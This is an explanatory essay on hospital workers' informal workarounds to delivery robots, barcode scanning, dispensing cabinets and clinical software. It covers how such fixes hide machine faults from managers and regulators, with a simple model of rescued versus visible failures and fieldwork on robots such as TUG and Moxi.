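# How frontline workers work around autonomous systems and what that hides from overseers

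## The machines, the workers and the people who oversee them

A workaround is an informal practice that departs from a system's intended procedure to get the work done. Nurses, porters, pharmacists and doctors now work beside delivery robots, barcode scanners, computer-controlled drug cabinets and software that generates warnings, predictions and text. When one of these machines fails or gets in the way, the person nearest to it often finds another way to finish the job. The people who buy, approve and regulate the machines are rarely there when this happens, and judge them mostly from records.

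In a hypothetical example, a nurse on a medical ward is supposed to scan the barcode on a drug and then the one on the patient's wristband before giving an evening dose, but the wristband has been through a shower and the scanner can't read it. The nurse instead scans a spare copy of the patient's barcode stuck to the medication cart. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes hospitals where copies were kept on carts in this way. The nurse knows the patient, has read the label and watches the right person swallow the tablet. The software receives two valid codes that match an order and records the dose as fully scanned. Some weeks later, the hospital's medication safety committee receives a report that counts the dose as a correct scan and doesn't show where the patient's barcode was when the nurse scanned it.

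The nurse could have pressed the override button and entered "wristband unreadable". The dose would then have counted as a missed scan with a recorded reason, and the committee would have had a clue that wristbands were failing.

### How each machine is meant to work

A delivery robot is a motorised cart that carries drugs, meals, linen, samples or waste along hospital corridors. One widely used model is the TUG, made by the Pittsburgh company Aethon. Before TUGs can make deliveries, Aethon has to map the hallways they will use. According to HEC Media's *High-Tech TUG Robots at Mercy Hospital St. Louis Help Nurses*, the company starts from a drawing of the building, sends a small mapping robot around those hallways, and programs the result into the TUGs. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a hospital where staff put packaged infusions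 into a robot's boxes and enter the destination department on a screen, and the robot sets off along a preprogrammed route.

Hospitals fit this routine to their own buildings. Dartmouth Health, in New Hampshire, bought three TUGs to carry drugs from its pharmacy to a distant new wing. Two run on a timetable and one is on call. They open and shut their own pharmacy door, their drawers unlock only for designated staff in designated places, and they carry no controlled substances. At a hospital in La Jolla, California, Scripps uses ten TUGs to carry meal trays. They travel the hallways and take the lifts alone while staff track them on iPads. A person meets each one in the lift lobby and carries the food the rest of the way.

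These robots are autonomous in that sensors and on-board computers let them steer and carry a load without an operator. *Autonomous Mobile Robots in Hospital Logistics* (2020) uses the word in this sense. The robots do not decide what to carry or who needs it. Kristina Tornbjerg Eriksen, who studied such robots in Danish hospitals, calls them "not particularly smart" in an article by Togeby for Aalborg University.

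Barcode medication administration is a check at the bedside. Its aim is to secure what nurses learn as the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Koppel and colleagues set out the intended sequence:

1. The nurse scans a staff badge to log in.
2. The nurse fetches the drugs from the supply area.
3. The nurse compares the labels with the electronic medication record.
4. The nurse scans the barcode on each drug.
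5. The nurse scans the patient's wristband.
6. The nurse gives the drugs.
7. The nurse documents that the patient has had them.

According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the wristband scan confirms the patient and the drug scan covers the other four rights. If the codes and the order do not match, the system beeps or shows a warning, and the nurse either changes course or overrides the warning and gives a reason. A nurse can also override when there is no readable code to scan. A central database logs every alert, override and administration. The system compares the codes with the order automatically, but it checks only what the nurse scans.

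A dispensing cabinet is a locked, computer-controlled drug store on the ward. Pharmacies traditionally filled a cassette of doses for each patient and sent it up to a medication cart. A cabinet keeps stock near the bedside, and its software controls who may take what. *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2019), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, describes cabinets as most hospitals' primary means of distributing drugs. Usually, a doctor enters an order and a pharmacist reviews it for allergies, unsafe doses and interactions before the nurse can withdraw the drug for that patient. Hospitals also add their own limits. In the intensive care units in *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units*, the cabinets stocked 253 of the 760 drugs in use, and nurses could collect a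 dose only within six hours of the time it was due.

The cabinets have an override that releases certain drugs before a pharmacist reviews the order, because a patient in crisis cannot wait. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, points out that this differs from a doctor overriding an allergy alert. The doctor has dismissed a warning, but the nurse who overrides a cabinet may not have received one, because the pharmacist who might have raised it has not yet looked at the order.

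Some hospitals also keep a robot in the central pharmacy. Technicians load it with barcoded packages, and it stores each one at a known position. When an order arrives, it picks the packages and drops them into a bin for a patient or a ward. Other pharmacy machines measure and mix injectable drugs. They work unattended inside their own enclosures, but people have to load them, clear jams and check what comes out. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) also counts cabinets as robotic technology, though it notes that the term has no standard definition.

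The remaining machines are software. Clinical decision support programs alert or advise clinicians, and the simplest ones follow fixed rules. When a doctor orders an antibiotic, the program checks the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs and against usual dose limits, and shows a warning if any rule matches. Many warnings are "soft stops", which the doctor can dismiss. A "hard stop" blocks the order until someone changes it. The program runs automatically but does not decide treatment, and a pharmacist or engineer can look up which rule triggered a warning.

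Machine-learning models replace written rules with patterns extracted from the records of earlier patients. A typical model uses vital signs, laboratory results and other chart data to calculate a risk, such as the risk that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recalculates the score as new data arrive. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or a response team, who examine the patient. The model is autonomous in that it scores patients without anyone requesting it, but the clinician still decides whether to treat. A high score is harder to explain than an alert triggered by a written rule, and the number of alerts depends heavily on where the hospital sets the threshold.

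Language-model tools produce text. The best known is the scribe, which listens to a consultation through a phone or microphone, transcribes it and drafts a clinical note. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft, and only the signed note becomes part of the medical record. Similar tools draft replies to patients' messages or summarise long charts. A scribe selects what to include and what to leave out, so in that respect it has more latitude than any of the other machines, but its draft has no formal authority until someone signs it. A doctor who deletes an invented symptom before signing has made a silent correction, meaning that a worker has fixed a fault and nobody has recorded it. Somebody may still be able to find the correction by comparing the draft with the signed note, if the vendor or the hospital has kept both.

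### Workarounds, overrides and their neighbours

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a workaround. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* quotes one definition as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow", though some workarounds last for years. In *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) reviewed 58 studies, defining workarounds as behaviour that may differ from what the organisation prescribes or intends, and that gets around a real or perceived hindrance to reach a goal or reach it more easily. The second part of this definition matters most for distinguishing workarounds from similar behaviour.

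An override is a departure that the system permits and records as an override. Overrides and workarounds overlap in the literature, and Koppel and colleagues used override logs as one of their sources on workarounds. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone judging a machine from its data, because a workaround may leave no record, or one that looks like ordinary use. *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005) describes staff who opened a cabinet through its "inventory" function, which exists for counting stock, and took drugs that no pharmacist had screened for the patient.

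Unlike an error, a workaround is usually deliberate. A nurse who scans a copied barcode, for example, means to scan it. If the copy belongs to the patient in the next bed, the nurse has made an error during a workaround, and an investigator would need to distinguish the two. The distinction is not always clear, because Debono and colleagues also found nurses who worked around a policy without knowing it existed.

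Sabotage differs from a workaround in its purpose. A saboteur wants the system to fail or somebody to come to harm, and Debono and colleagues excluded intentionally malicious violations from their review for that reason. *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems* describes people who bypass or alter a formal process so that they can fulfil its task in another way, whereas somebody who refuses a system declines to take part in it. In practice, a workaround and a refusal can look the same. A nurse might give a drug without scanning because the scanner's battery has died, which is a workaround, or because they object to using the scanner on principle, which is a refusal. Debono and colleagues ran into this problem and sometimes had to classify a behaviour by the reasons given for it.

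Workarounds take place in the gap between what safety researchers call work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is the procedure as designers and managers describe it, and work-as-done is the practice as staff carry it out. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), a study of two Australian hospitals, compared the two by first mapping the prescribed steps from policies, training sessions and interviews with the people who had installed the software. The researchers then followed nurses through their shifts and noted each departure from the map.

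Invisible labour is work that a system needs to function but that no job description, budget or performance figure includes. Meeting a meal robot at the lift is visible work if it is on someone's rota, but walking down a corridor to move a linen trolley out of the robot's way probably isn't on anyone's. The Australian researchers note that nurses themselves may not think such fixes are worth mentioning, because they are used to solving problems.

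A near miss is an error or fault that could have harmed a patient but did not. Some organisations use the term more narrowly, for errors that somebody caught before they reached the patient. A wrong tablet that a patient swallowed without ill effect is a near miss only in the broad sense. An incident report is a record of a harm, near miss or hazard that someone files with a hospital, safety organisation, manufacturer or regulator. Pennsylvania's state reporting system, which Grissinger's analysis draws on, grades each medication report by letter. Grades from C onwards mean the error reached the patient, and grades from E onwards mean it did harm.

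### What reaches the overseers

An overseer is anyone who judges a system without working beside it. The closest to the work are ward and department managers, who typically see a dashboard showing the share of doses scanned or alerts answered, and hear whatever staff choose to tell them. Committees sit above the managers. Grissinger recommends that a hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee, or its medication safety committee, approve the policies on overrides, and that hospitals review the machines' override reports. At the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied, such meetings began with computer data on alerts and overrides, which experts and frontline users then discussed. Grissinger cautions that override reports do not always show why a person overrode the machine, or what happened to the patient if the override contributed to an error.

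In the United States, the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation, also grades many hospitals on safety. Its standard for barcode scanning requires hospitals to have the system in every unit of certain types, such as intensive care and surgical wards. In the units that have it, nurses must scan both the patient and the drug for 95% of bedside doses. Hospitals show this with a report from their own software, which should record when the patient received the drug, on which unit, and whether the nurse scanned the drug and the patient before giving the dose (Leapfrog Group, 2026). Only drugs that carry a barcode are counted. Nationally, 47% of graded hospitals met the standard in 2018 and 93% in 2025 (Leapfrog Group, 2026).

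Besides the percentage, the standard requires hospitals to adopt at least six of eight practices for preventing workarounds, including spare equipment, a help desk that responds in real time, a committee that reviews scanning data, and observation of staff as they use the scanners. Observation is the most likely to reveal a copied wristband, because someone watches staff on the ward. However, hospitals can leave out two of the eight practices, and a hospital that has already reached 95% in all its units may mark the item on improvement projects as not applicable.

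The robot vendor Aethon reports about 5 million deliveries a year in *We are robo-makers* and lists the customers with the busiest fleets, led by University Health with 185,527 deliveries. The page also gives miles travelled, but not how many runs required a person to free or restart a robot. Aethon may well have such figures. Yardi's *Medical Robots*, a weak source because it is a blog post from a property-software company, describes a team in Pittsburgh that monitors every TUG around the clock. Hospitals report similar totals to their boards and to the public. Parkview (2024), a health system in Indiana, reported 41,510 deliveries for 2023 and estimated that its 11 robots did the work of 20 full-time employees. The announcement doesn't make clear whether that estimate subtracts the time staff spend looking after the robots.

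Accreditors and regulators are furthest from the ward. An accreditor reads policies and records and sends surveyors to the hospital from time to time. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, learns of faults in devices already on the market largely through reports, most of them from manufacturers. State bodies such as the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority receive reports from hospitals. Each report lists a drug, a care area and a harm score, and describes the event in as much or as little detail as the hospital provides. Unlike the logs that scanners and cabinets record automatically, an incident report exists only if someone decided the event was worth the time to write up.

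## Why a worker's fix can hide a machine's fault

A worker who has just freed a stuck linen robot has little reason to write a report, since the linen is on its way and there is other work to do. The theory of why unreported fixes matter to overseers comes mostly from research on control rooms, accidents, office work and nursing.

### The jobs that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries, where operators monitor a plant from a control room. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

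Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring a process and controlling it by hand. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has only been monitoring a process may be clumsy at controlling it, and usually has to take over when it is already behaving oddly. Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore tend to watch a machine less well the longer it has run without trouble. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

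*Ironies of Automation* also explains how an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by continually correcting for small changes. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further to hold the level, and the operator sees a normal reading until the valve is wide open and the level starts to drop. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

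Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes how an automatic controller can hide a fault from operators by compensating for it. In a hospital, a worker often hides a machine's fault from managers in much the same way. If a porter pushes a robot out of the same doorway every morning, the delivery figures stay steady, and a manager who sees only those figures won't know that the robot keeps getting stuck.

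In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook argues that systems such as hospitals and power networks always contain flaws, and that they keep running because they have backups and because people make them work. A catastrophe requires several small failures to combine, and practitioners block most of the failures that reach everyday operations. Cook adds that outsiders misread this work, seeing practitioners as producers in quiet periods and as a defence against failure only after an accident. The treatise is a list of 18 short propositions without supporting data, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

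Managers can't easily work out what happens on the ward by imagining it. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, distinguishes plans people make for their own work from plans they make for other people's. People notice at once when their own work departs from the plan, and they adjust. But people who write procedures for others to follow later and elsewhere get little feedback, and much of it is late or incomplete. Hollnagel thinks it is practically impossible to predict how work will unfold under those conditions.

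Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, add that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the setting. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, an introduction to the same journal issue, describes the three kinds of invisibility they discuss. Some workers go unnoticed as people, as domestic workers often do. Some work, such as nursing, happens in plain sight but fades into the background. Other work is hidden when it is reduced to numbers. People on a ward can see a nurse move a trolley out of a robot's way, but a manager who reads a table of delivery times won't.

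Nardi warns that restructuring often eliminates valuable work because nobody knew it was being done, so the new plan includes no time or staff for it. Nardi's example is Apple's company library, which closed during budget cuts shortly after an executive toured it and remarked that the engineers should already know all this.

### Nurses who fix the problem and move on

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, counted how often nurses tell others about the problems they fix. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours, then interviewed 12 nurses at seven of those hospitals. They chose every hospital after the first for its reputation for excellent nursing, to see how good hospitals handle failures.

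They recorded 194 failures. Of these, 166 were what they called problems, where something a nurse needed was missing or something was in the way. The other 28 were errors, tasks that someone did wrongly or unnecessarily and could have avoided with information that already existed.

For 93% of the problems, the nurse got hold of whatever was missing and carried on, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also includes some step towards removing the cause. They set a low bar, counting any behaviour that drew attention to the problem, but only 7% of responses met it. ISMP's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* summarises an earlier report by Tucker and colleagues that gives the same 7% figure. It adds that only one case led to a system change that made the problem less likely to recur.

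One night nurse ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took several sets from its supply. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and the people who stock the wards would not have learned from her fix that they had sent too little. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift on such workarounds.

Tucker and Edmondson did not think the nurses were careless. Nine out of ten of those they watched for a whole shift stayed on afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. A quick fix also takes time that the nurse might have spent on the cause, so the problem recurs and needs another quick fix. Tucker and Edmondson call the ward's apparent equilibrium illusory because the nurses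 gradually wear out and some leave. They advise managers who hear nothing about failures to suspect that they themselves are too rarely present or too unreceptive, rather than assume all is well.

This is good evidence of a habit, but it doesn't show how often workers report machine faults. Most of the failures didn't involve automation, and broken equipment was only part of one of the five problem categories. Nurses might report a stuck robot more readily than missing linen, especially if the vendor runs a helpline. The sample was also small and lopsided, with a third of the observation time spent in one intensive care unit.

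### Four ways the information gets lost

The simplest case is a worker fixing a problem without reporting it. For example, a delivery robot might stop at a fire door and carry on once a porter holds the door open. The hospital counts the delivery as completed. The robot's log may show the pause, but it probably won't show that a person ended it.

Bypassing a safeguard hides a lack of protection instead of a fault. Policy at the Australian hospitals in *I know I shouldn't but …* required nurses to take a computer on a trolley to the bedside and check the patient's armband for every drug. Nurses often left the trolley behind, which one described as being "naughty". The right patient usually still gets the right drug, so there is no fault to correct and no harm to report. Overseers don't see that nurses skipped the check and that the next mix-up could get through. If the hospital's error rate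 stays low, they may credit the check with preventing errors even when nurses hadn't done it.

Some workarounds leave a record that looks normal. Nurses in the same study sometimes gave drugs early and waited until the scheduled time to sign for them, which made them look punctual. At one of the hospitals, the software showed overdue doses next to patients' names, where colleagues could easily see whose they were, and nurses took these alerts as signs of personal failure. The staff who ran the software acknowledged that its times did not always match events on the ward. A false time can mislead more than a blank, because a blank gives someone a reason to ask what happened.

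Finally, staff may quietly stop using a system that the organisation still counts as deployed. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were there. A survey would still have counted it as automated. A hospital might list a prediction tool as live on 20 wards when the staff on half of them have stopped opening its alerts. Those wards would make few complaints about the tool, which head office could mistake for satisfaction.

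An act can belong to more than one of these categories. A nurse who scans a spare wristband barcode both bypasses a safeguard and creates a normal-looking record.

### The arithmetic of rescued failures

Silent correction is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Let N be the number of tasks a machine attempts. The fault rate, f, is the share of those tasks that would go wrong if nobody stepped in. The catch rate, c, is the share of those faults that a person notices and puts right before they do damage. If nobody reports the corrected faults, the number of failures that overseers see is:

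N × f × (1 − c)

In a hypothetical hospital, Robot A attempts 1,000 deliveries in a month, and 150 of them would fail without help, a fault rate of 15%. Staff rescue 140 of those, a catch rate of about 93%. Ten deliveries fail, so the manager sees a robot that succeeds 99% of the time.

The hospital then cuts staff, and the remaining workers manage only 70 rescues. Visible failures rise from 10 to 80, even though the robot is working exactly as it did before. The manager might reasonably think the robot has broken down and call the vendor.

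Robot B is much more reliable, with a fault rate of 2%. Staff watch it less closely and catch only half of its 20 faults, so it also has ten visible failures.

| Illustrative case, 1,000 deliveries | Faults | Rescues | Failures overseers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, usual staffing | 150 | 140 | 10 |
| Robot A, rescues halved | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| Robot B, usual staffing | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot B, rescues halved | 20 | 5 | 15 |

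With the usual staffing, outcomes alone can't show whether a machine has few faults or staff are fixing most of them. The manager sees the failures that remain, but not how many faults occurred or what share staff fixed. Ten failures in 1,000 are therefore compatible with any fault rate from 1% upwards. The difference appears only when staff stop helping. A machine that depends heavily on rescues is also sensitive to small changes in staffing. If staff miss ten more of Robot A's faults, its visible failures double from ten to 20.

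Reports of corrected faults could help. Let r be the chance that somebody reports a fault after putting it right. Overseers then also receive N × f × c × r reports, and the total number of faults they know about is:

N × f × (1 − c) + N × f × c × r

With Tucker and Edmondson's 7% as a stand-in for r, Robot A's 140 rescues lead to about ten reports, and Robot B's ten rescues lead to one at most in a typical month. Overseers who knew r could use these counts to tell the two machines apart. But a safety committee that assumed staff report half of their rescues would infer only 20 rescues from Robot A's ten reports. After adding the ten failures, it would estimate a fault rate of 3% when the true rate is 15%.

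The number of reports can fall even as failures rise. After the staffing cut, Robot A's 70 rescues generate about five reports, half as many as before, in the same month that its failures increase eightfold. A manager who tracked only near-miss reports would think things were improving.

There are reasons to expect r to be low. According to ISMP, the earlier report by Tucker and colleagues suggested that staff who speak up about system failures, however small, risk being seen as complainers. Reporting a failure may also require the worker to admit to breaking a rule. Nurses in the Australian study thought that managers tacitly expected them to work around policy but would not support them if something went wrong. *Real-Time Reporting of Small Operational Failures in Nursing Care* traces most adverse events in healthcare to small process failures that are common enough to be taken for granted.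 Workers probably seldom report these failures for that reason.

The formula assumes that overseers see every fault that staff miss, but a wrong drug may go unnoticed by everyone. It also treats the fault rate and the catch rate as independent, but Bainbridge's argument about vigilance implies that they aren't. Suppose the vendor upgrades Robot A until its fault rate falls from 15% to 2%. Staff get used to a robot that rarely needs correcting, stop watching it closely, and their catch rate falls from 93% to 50%. There are still ten failures a month, so the hospital may conclude that the upgrade was a waste of money. Experiments that plant known errors can measure a catch rate directly, but the result may not hold once the machine or the workload changes.

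Counting faults as separate events is another simplification. Alastalo and Lehto's *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work* examines a software robot meant to automate one small step of checking data in Finnish primary healthcare. Technical breakdowns were a fairly minor problem compared with the robot's continuing need for human help. A log of breakdowns would make such a system look much more self-sufficient than it is.

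### The case for adaptation

A large part of the safety literature doesn't see the worker's fix as a problem. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two ways of thinking about safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when few things go wrong, and managers try to find and fix the faulty part or person. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, and managers try to understand how people make that happen.

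Hollnagel and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify clinical work in advance because patients and conditions vary too much, so staff continually adjust what they do. These adjustments usually succeed and occasionally fail, so good and bad outcomes have the same origin, and a manager who tries to eliminate the variation will also damage the work that goes well. Some health systems, they note, have more than 2,000 policies technically in force and would shut down if staff had to consult all of them continuously. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to the safety profession. The profession's usual remedies, such as training, procedures and automation, aim to control human variability, but few of them would work without that variability.

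Some of the Australian nurses, for example, broke procedure by leaving the computer outside the rooms of infectious patients because they did not want to spread resistant bacteria. They knew this made a drug error more likely, so they improvised other checks. Sometimes a colleague stood at the door and read out the record while the nurse prepared the drug.

On this view, Robot A and its helpers could be a good arrangement, and how the robot would perform alone may not matter because nobody intends to run it alone. That is a fair reply if the only question is whether patients are safe this month. It is much weaker if the hospital is about to cut the helpers, or if another hospital is about to buy the robot because of its 99% success rate.

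A workaround can also expose a fault. Any visitor who knows the procedure can tell from a row of spare wristband barcodes on a medication cart that something is wrong with the scanning, and staff sometimes explain a fault in the comment they enter with an override. Hollnagel argues that the gap between plan and practice should be treated as a source of information, not only as a problem to eliminate.

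Both groups want overseers to know about the fixes. Hollnagel and colleagues criticize conventional safety management for treating a low count of bad outcomes as proof of safety, and they want managers to leave their desks and watch ordinary work. Tucker and Edmondson's ideal employee is a "noisy complainer" who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply department. The two groups disagree about what to do next. Tucker and Edmondson would remove the cause, while Hollnagel and colleagues put more weight on preserving people's capacity to adapt. If a robot sticks at the same door every morning, removing the cause seems clearly better. That is less clear for the isolation rooms, where a stricter rule could do harm.

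### What evidence would test these claims

To test the claim that rescues hide faults, observers would need to count rescues on the ward and compare them with the logs and reports for the same shifts. This would let them estimate f, c and r together. The claim would be false for a particular machine if the observers saw few rescues, or if the records already showed most of them.

Changes in staffing offer another way to test whether a machine depends on workers' help. If it does, its visible failures should rise when fewer people are around, even though the machine hasn't changed. Comparing day with night could mislead, because corridors are emptier at night and a robot may have fewer faults then. A more convincing test would compare a hospital where staffing suddenly changed with a similar hospital where it didn't.

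The other ways of losing information need different measurements. To find out whether staff bypass a safeguard, someone has to watch the check or plant a harmless test error and see whether anyone catches it. To detect records that look normal but don't match what happened, researchers can compare the recorded time or place with an independent source, such as an observer's notes. To measure quiet disuse, a hospital can divide the number of times staff used a system by the number of times they could have used it, for each ward and shift.

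The claim that adaptation keeps patients safe is harder to test. Researchers would need to compare outcomes under similar conditions when staff adapt and when they follow the procedure. But staff adapt most when they are short of time or equipment, so researchers who made a crude comparison would blame the workaround for harm that the shortage caused. They could make the test fairer by randomly assigning some wards to strict enforcement and counting all the consequences, including late doses, infections and drug errors.

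To test whether workarounds expose faults, researchers could follow a sample of them and record how many led somebody to repair the machine or change the procedure. Tucker and Edmondson's figure of 7% suggests that few would, at least on wards where nobody looks for them.

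## Fieldwork on hospital delivery robots

Researchers who have followed delivery robots around hospitals describe a good deal of help from staff, but they have seldom counted it. Their studies show what the help consists of, who gives it, and why managers see so little of it on their screens, but are much less useful for estimating how often the robots fail.

### Kitchen staff and porters in a Danish basement

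In 2016, a medium-sized Danish hospital installed mobile robots to pull heavy carts of cutlery through its basement so that the kitchen staff wouldn't have to. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, describe how the robots were working in May 2020. They interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, and watched two robots at work. Kitchen staff also gave Tornbjerg tours of their daily routines and explained which parts involved the robots.

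The corridors were narrow, and the robots shared them with patients, clinicians, cyclists and porters driving trucks. The hospital had marked one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for heavy traffic, but had not formally assigned the robots to either. The hospital and the robots' developers later marked robot lanes at the junctions, and people expected the robots to stay in them. The robots often didn't, because they had to steer around obstacles. If a person or object came too close, a robot's sensors made it stop, and if it couldn't get past, it waited until the way was clear. Staff who left a box in the corridor usually didn't know this could hold up a robot, which might stand there until its battery ran down.

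Eight of the 16 kitchen workers did some of the robots' tasks themselves because they felt they couldn't rely on the machines. This is a partial case of the quiet disuse described earlier. The kitchen staff also ended up looking after the robots, so Tornbjerg and Kanstrup call the staff "caretakers".

The porters had more reason to dislike the robots, since they got no benefit from them. The robots drove slowly, often down the middle of the corridor, where a truck couldn't get around them. Some porters switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, who call this interference and sabotage, found that it was not uncommon. A porter who switches off a robot to get a truck past may only want to finish a delivery, which is closer to a workaround, but pouring food into a robot is hard to explain that way.

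When a robot failed to turn up, the kitchen staff could not be sure whether it had a technical fault or someone had interfered with it. Their tablet showed where the robots were, but not what they were doing or what progress they were making. If it showed a robot standing still in a side corridor, the software might have failed, the robot might be waiting for someone to move a box, or a porter might have turned it off. All three would look the same on the map, and a porter who had turned it off would be unlikely to say so. A kitchen worker would have to walk over to find out, and could then fetch the cart with little extra effort.

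A robot's fault rate depends partly on the building and the people in it, so a robot that rarely stops in an empty corridor may stop constantly in a crowded one. An overseer who counted every abandoned run in the basement as a breakdown would blame the robots for some of what the porters did.

The figure of half comes from 16 people in one hospital, which is too few to generalise from. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others, so annoyed workers may have led them to other annoyed workers. The hospital had also skipped a pilot, which might have exposed some of these problems before the robots went into service. May 2020 was an unusual time for hospitals because the COVID-19 pandemic had begun a few months earlier.

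Tornbjerg, now publishing as Tornbjerg Eriksen, later did fieldwork at three Danish hospitals. Her thesis, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), again found unrealistic expectations and extra work for staff. It calls for hospitals to decide clearly which staff are responsible for the robots and to employ dedicated support personnel, which would at least make the caretaking part of someone's official job. Because she worked on both projects, the thesis extends the basement study more than it independently confirms it.

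### Why one ward's robot works better than another's

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) compared wards that used the same robot in the same hospital. It found that post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, fitted the robot into their work and social life, while medical units resisted it. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot created more work than it saved. Their corridors were also busier and more cluttered, so the robot broke down more often on its way.

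*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short summary of the same research, reports that the robot ran to a fixed timetable and needed a person to load linen into its tray. In oncology, staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room, and if nobody was there when the robot came, the linen didn't go. The post-natal unit had a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients and was always around to load the linen.

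A hospital-wide success rate would hide the difference between these wards. A prospective buyer who toured only the post-partum unit would get a much better impression of the robot and might not notice that its performance depended on having a worker to spare. The catch rate in the earlier arithmetic also depends on staffing, since people can rescue a robot only when they are nearby and free.

According to Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, a 2012 study by Ljungblad and colleagues, *Hospital robot at work*, proposed that staff may see a robot as an alien, a machine, a worker or a work partner, and that their view can change as they work with it more closely. Someone who sees the robot as a partner might help it through a door without reporting the problem, while someone who sees it as a machine might report that it is broken. Whether these views predict what staff report to overseers is an open question.

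### Moxi at MultiCare

Moxi is a 300-pound robot on wheels with one arm, storage compartments and glowing eyes. Its maker, Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, sells it as a way to spare nurses from running errands. MultiCare, a system of 13 hospitals in Washington State, had 14 of the robots in five hospitals at the peak of its trial. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* (2026) draws largely on accounts from nurses at two of those five.

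Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, first encountered the delivery robot Moxi in the summer of 2023. She said that it often got lost in the corridors, had trouble with lift buttons, and spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. Eventually it needed a human handler to go around with it, and nurses joked about this.

Lapkin and her colleagues did not trust Moxi with blood samples. They worried that it would get lost between floors and reach the lab too late, and they would have to draw new samples from patients in critical condition. Another nurse at the hospital, who did not want to be named, said they used Moxi to send candy to other floors more than for anything else.

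The nurses' caution also affected what could be learned from Moxi's record, since the robot had no chance to lose a blood sample it was never given. If staff give the robot only deliveries that can safely be late, it will have few serious failures, and a manager may take this as evidence that it is ready for more important work.

Good Samaritan got rid of Moxi in July 2024, and Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, did so in August 2025. Tacoma General's management explained in an email that use of the robots "was not extensive". A usage figure can reveal quiet disuse but not the reason for it. Nurses might have made little use of the robots because they didn't trust them or had little for them to carry. Both hospitals already had pneumatic tubes for sending small items between floors.

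Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, told Proof News that MultiCare was an important early partner and had helped refine how the robot used lifts. She said Diligent kept engineers on site for an extended period to learn from real hospital conditions and make changes quickly. She also argued that tubes and robots do different jobs, since Moxi can carry bulkier loads and make several stops. MultiCare's spokesperson said the organisation had learned a great deal about what worked and what needed adjusting. These replies fit reasonably well with the nurses' account, since an engineer who is there to improve the robot may look to a nurse like a handler.

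The American Hospital Association's *Telling the Hospital Story* gives a more positive account of Moxi at another hospital in the system, MultiCare Deaconess in Spokane. It describes the robot as moving around "on its own" and taking samples to labs. Moxi may well have worked better there, since the building and the staff were different. But someone deciding whether to buy one could read that account without learning that a sister hospital's robot had needed an escort.

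Proof News relied on a handful of nurses, some of them anonymous, who had reasons to be unhappy. Moxi arrived during contract negotiations, when nurses were asking for more staff to cover their breaks, and one nurse said it felt as though robots were worth spending money on and nurses weren't. The state nurses' association later published a mock obituary for the robot. The article also cites a researcher who found 19 Reddit users with direct experience of Moxi. All of them viewed it negatively, but people who are content with a delivery robot probably don't post about it much. Of 14 hospitals that the reporters contacted, five confirmed that they still used Moxi. The other nine didn't respond and may still have been using it.

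Other reporting found nurses who liked the robot. In Medical Xpress' *Jetsons-style robots invading Chicago area hospitals* (2022), nurses worried before the trial that Moxi would break down or get stuck with a patient's medication on board, but became more optimistic after it succeeded. Diligent's workers accompanied the robots at first to help them learn the routes, and the robots later travelled mostly by themselves. A handler may therefore be needed only during setup, but at Good Samaritan, by Lapkin's account, the handler came after the robot had run into trouble.

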